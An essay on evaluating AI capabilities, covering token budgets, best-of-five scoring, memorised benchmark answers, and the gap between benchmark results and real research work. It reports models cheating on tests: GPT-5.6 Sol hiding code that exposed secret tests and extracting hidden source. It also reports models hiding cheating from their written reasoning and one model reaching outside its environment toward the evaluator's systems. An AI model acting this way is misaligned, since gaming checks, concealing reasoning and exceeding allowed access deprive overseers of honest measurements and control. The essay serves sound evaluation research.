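Persistence can also be dangerous when the test is broken. AISI set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. A model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. An evaluator who responds to every failure by raising the budget would give such a model more time to do this.

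The cheating doesn't seem to explain the large gains that AISI measured with bigger token budgets. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and to its knowledge no model has got away with cheating in them. That assurance depends on the review, because the models' answers and written reasoning are unreliable evidence of cheating. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

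### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a score almost meaningless if it happens on the tasks that matter most. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

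METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how one set of runs can produce such different results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. If success falls with task length at the rate used in the earlier example (b = 1), the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. Counting the four cheating attempts as failures gives 16 × 4/6, or about 11 hours. Discarding them gives 16 × 4/2, or 32 hours, and counting them as successes gives 16 × 8/2, or 64 hours.

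Each rule can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success makes the estimate too high if the model couldn't. Discarding the attempts can also make the estimate too high, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve, in which case its failures are removed. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

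METR's usual rule is the safest way to set a minimum, since it counts only successes achieved without cheating, as far as METR could tell. But the result can still badly understate the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. METR thinks prompts and the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could therefore close the loophole, state the rule against cheating more clearly and run the task again.

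A successful cheat can also be evidence of a different ability. Extracting hidden source code is weak evidence that a model can write the program, but it may take real hacking skill. A team assessing cybersecurity risk shouldn't ignore that evidence just because the cheat invalidated a software test.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other OpenAI benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That was reasonable when its own test had failed, but because the conclusion depended largely on earlier results, METR would have had difficulty detecting a large jump in ability.

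### When one success in several counts as a pass

Best-of-many scoring gives a model full credit if any of its attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Someone who asks the model once, or who can't tell which of five answers is right, will still succeed only about 20% of the time.

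The formula doesn't work for an average over many tasks. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but with five attempts it still solves only a fifth of them. To calculate the five-attempt score, evaluators need to count the successes on each task.

Giving a model credit for any correct answer within a single attempt can also make it look too capable, because people usually act on the first or last answer. McFadyen and colleagues credited any correct submission in their main analysis of computing budgets. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

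This reanalysis lowers the scores but does not change the study's main conclusions. Gains from longer runs and from parallel attempts followed the same pattern under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks, so a user may not need to know the right answer in advance.

Telling the model when it is right can also inflate the gain from a larger budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from its usual level added 15.5 percentage points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. On FrontierMath, the figures were 11.9 and 11.4, so someone without an answer key could get almost all of the gain.

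The main reply to the charge of generous scoring is that some users can check results themselves. An attacker can try five exploits on a server and see which one works. The right figure for the danger from that attacker is 67%, and 20% would understate it, unless the failed attempts alert the defenders.

Even an imperfect check helps. Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of being correct, and a user goes through up to five and takes the first that looks right. If the user accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, they end up with a correct answer about 54% of the time, a wrong one 24% of the time and nothing the rest of the time. If they accept half of all wrong answers instead, the chance of ending with a correct one falls to 31%. The realistic figure therefore depends on how well the user can judge the work, which varies between fields much more than the model's ability to produce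 five answers.

### Answers the model has already seen

Public benchmarks often end up on the internet with their solutions, and developers train models on internet text. A model may then repeat an answer it has memorised. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve 40% of the others, it will score 58%, although it would score about 40% on new questions of the same kind.

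Memorised answers can also exaggerate progress. Newer models have more recent training data, which is more likely to include a benchmark that came out two years ago. This was one of the concerns about the public FrontierMath problems. Memorisation should have less effect on the measured gain from a larger budget, since a model that has memorised an answer can usually give it early in the run.

To check whether a model has memorised answers, evaluators can ask it for the answer without letting it work on the task, as Palisade did with its hacking tasks. They can also read transcripts for correct answers given without any calculation, or compare scores on public questions with scores on new ones. A much lower score on the new questions suggests memorisation, provided they aren't harder.

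It is better to use tasks whose answers the model can't have seen. Bing Liu, head of research at the data company Scale AI and a co-author of the SWE-Bench Pro paper, gave contamination as one reason for building that benchmark, according to the software company Tessl. He also named ambiguous tasks and narrow automatic tests. Such tests can reject a good solution that works in an unexpected way or accept a bad one that happens to pass.

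Testing agents on unpublished research is a stricter safeguard, because they can't have trained on the results or find them online. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which agents work on the main question of a paper that hasn't come out yet. The researchers used two such papers and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

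The result shows how much open-ended research differs from tasks with a checkable answer. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. But two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach.

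The agents may also have been capable of more, since a test that carefully prevents overestimation can still have weak elicitation. Both runs ended hours before the deadline with over half of the budget for model use unspent, although the agents were told to spend it. METR's guidelines list stopping early with budget left as a possible spurious failure.

### How well do benchmark scores predict real work?

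A score that involves no cheating or memorised answers can still overstate how well a model would do everyday work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR scores its tasks automatically, which rules out work where success is a matter of judgement. The tasks involve no other agents, rarely require the model to conserve a limited resource, and rarely punish mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

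Training may widen this difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America explains. Developers can therefore most easily improve the work that is easiest to benchmark.

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared benchmarks with company records of real work. It estimates that models complete research tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks take a person no more than about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, or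 41 times as long. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times come from skilled programmers, but Naam acknowledges that an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap for OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about 3-fold. Naam's benchmark estimates are also projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the data he cites, five points on that index correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a small error in the index changes the projection a lot.

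The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the company's latest estimates of how often AI agents succeeded on their own at tasks its researchers gave them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's success curve through each month's two rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives rough time horizons.

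| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% result would fit Naam's claim that real work is falling behind the forecasts, since he uses that standard, but the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. The data support any particular ratio less well than they support the broader conclusion that agents are less reliable in real work than on benchmarks.

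The rise in the success rates of OpenAI's agents is also hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in the tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn which jobs suit an agent, its success rate will rise even if the agent stays the same, but if they start to trust it with harder jobs, the rate will understate its improvement.

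Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% on requests to monitor training runs to 35% on requests to launch them and 25% on requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain errors that take substantial effort to correct.

A system can also look too capable if tasks completed with human help count as successes. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out uncertain ones. It found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks show that a researcher and an agent could do the work together, but not that the agent could have done it alone.

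An agent that often fails alone can still speed up research. Naam reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. He also cites economists who think increased spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

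### Too low and too high at the same time

A single score can understate a model's peak ability (what it can do with good tools, plenty of tokens and a skilled user) and overstate its everyday reliability (how often it succeeds with the instructions, tools and interruptions of normal work). This is because a test usually gives the model fewer resources than a determined attacker might, but clearer tasks than an office does.

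AISI estimated a time horizon for hacking tasks of two hours at its smaller token budget and 14 hours at the larger one. Even the two-hour estimate is far above Naam's figure of 16 minutes for research work at OpenAI. The comparison is loose, because the models, subjects and ways of timing people all differ. Still, it shows why real-world failures don't refute the evidence that tests underestimate ability. A real task can also go wrong because somebody gave the agent vague instructions or a broken tool, and a more careful user might get much more out of the same model.

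### Reporting a floor and a realistic value

Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by publishing at least two results. The first is a floor, the level of ability the model has demonstrated under stated conditions. The second is a realistic value, an estimate of how often the model will succeed for a particular group of users.

| Result | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for peak ability | Best scaffold, 50 million tokens, at least one valid success in five attempts | 62% |
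| Success per attempt | Same scaffold and budget, no feedback, final answer only | 35% |
| Realistic value | Ordinary tools and budget, instructions written by typical users, final answer only | 20% |

A developer deciding whether to add safeguards against hacking should start from 62% and add a safety margin, because attackers can try repeatedly and see what works. A company deciding whether to let the model repair code unsupervised should start from 20%. The middle row separates the effect of counting the best of five attempts from the effect of the better tools, larger budget and clearer instructions.

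The floor is sound only if the successes are real, so before publishing it, the team should remove any that came from cheating or memorised answers and say how many it removed. If the result depends on how doubtful runs are counted, the team can report the score under each counting rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. McFadyen and colleagues recommend showing performance across a range of computing budgets, which lets readers find the budget closest to their own.

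The realistic value is harder to measure before release, because the team has to guess who will use the model and for what. The team can start with a sample of users' real requests, including unclear ones, and have people in the field judge the finished work. After release, the developer can compare that estimate with actual use if it records which tasks people chose to delegate and how often they had to step in.
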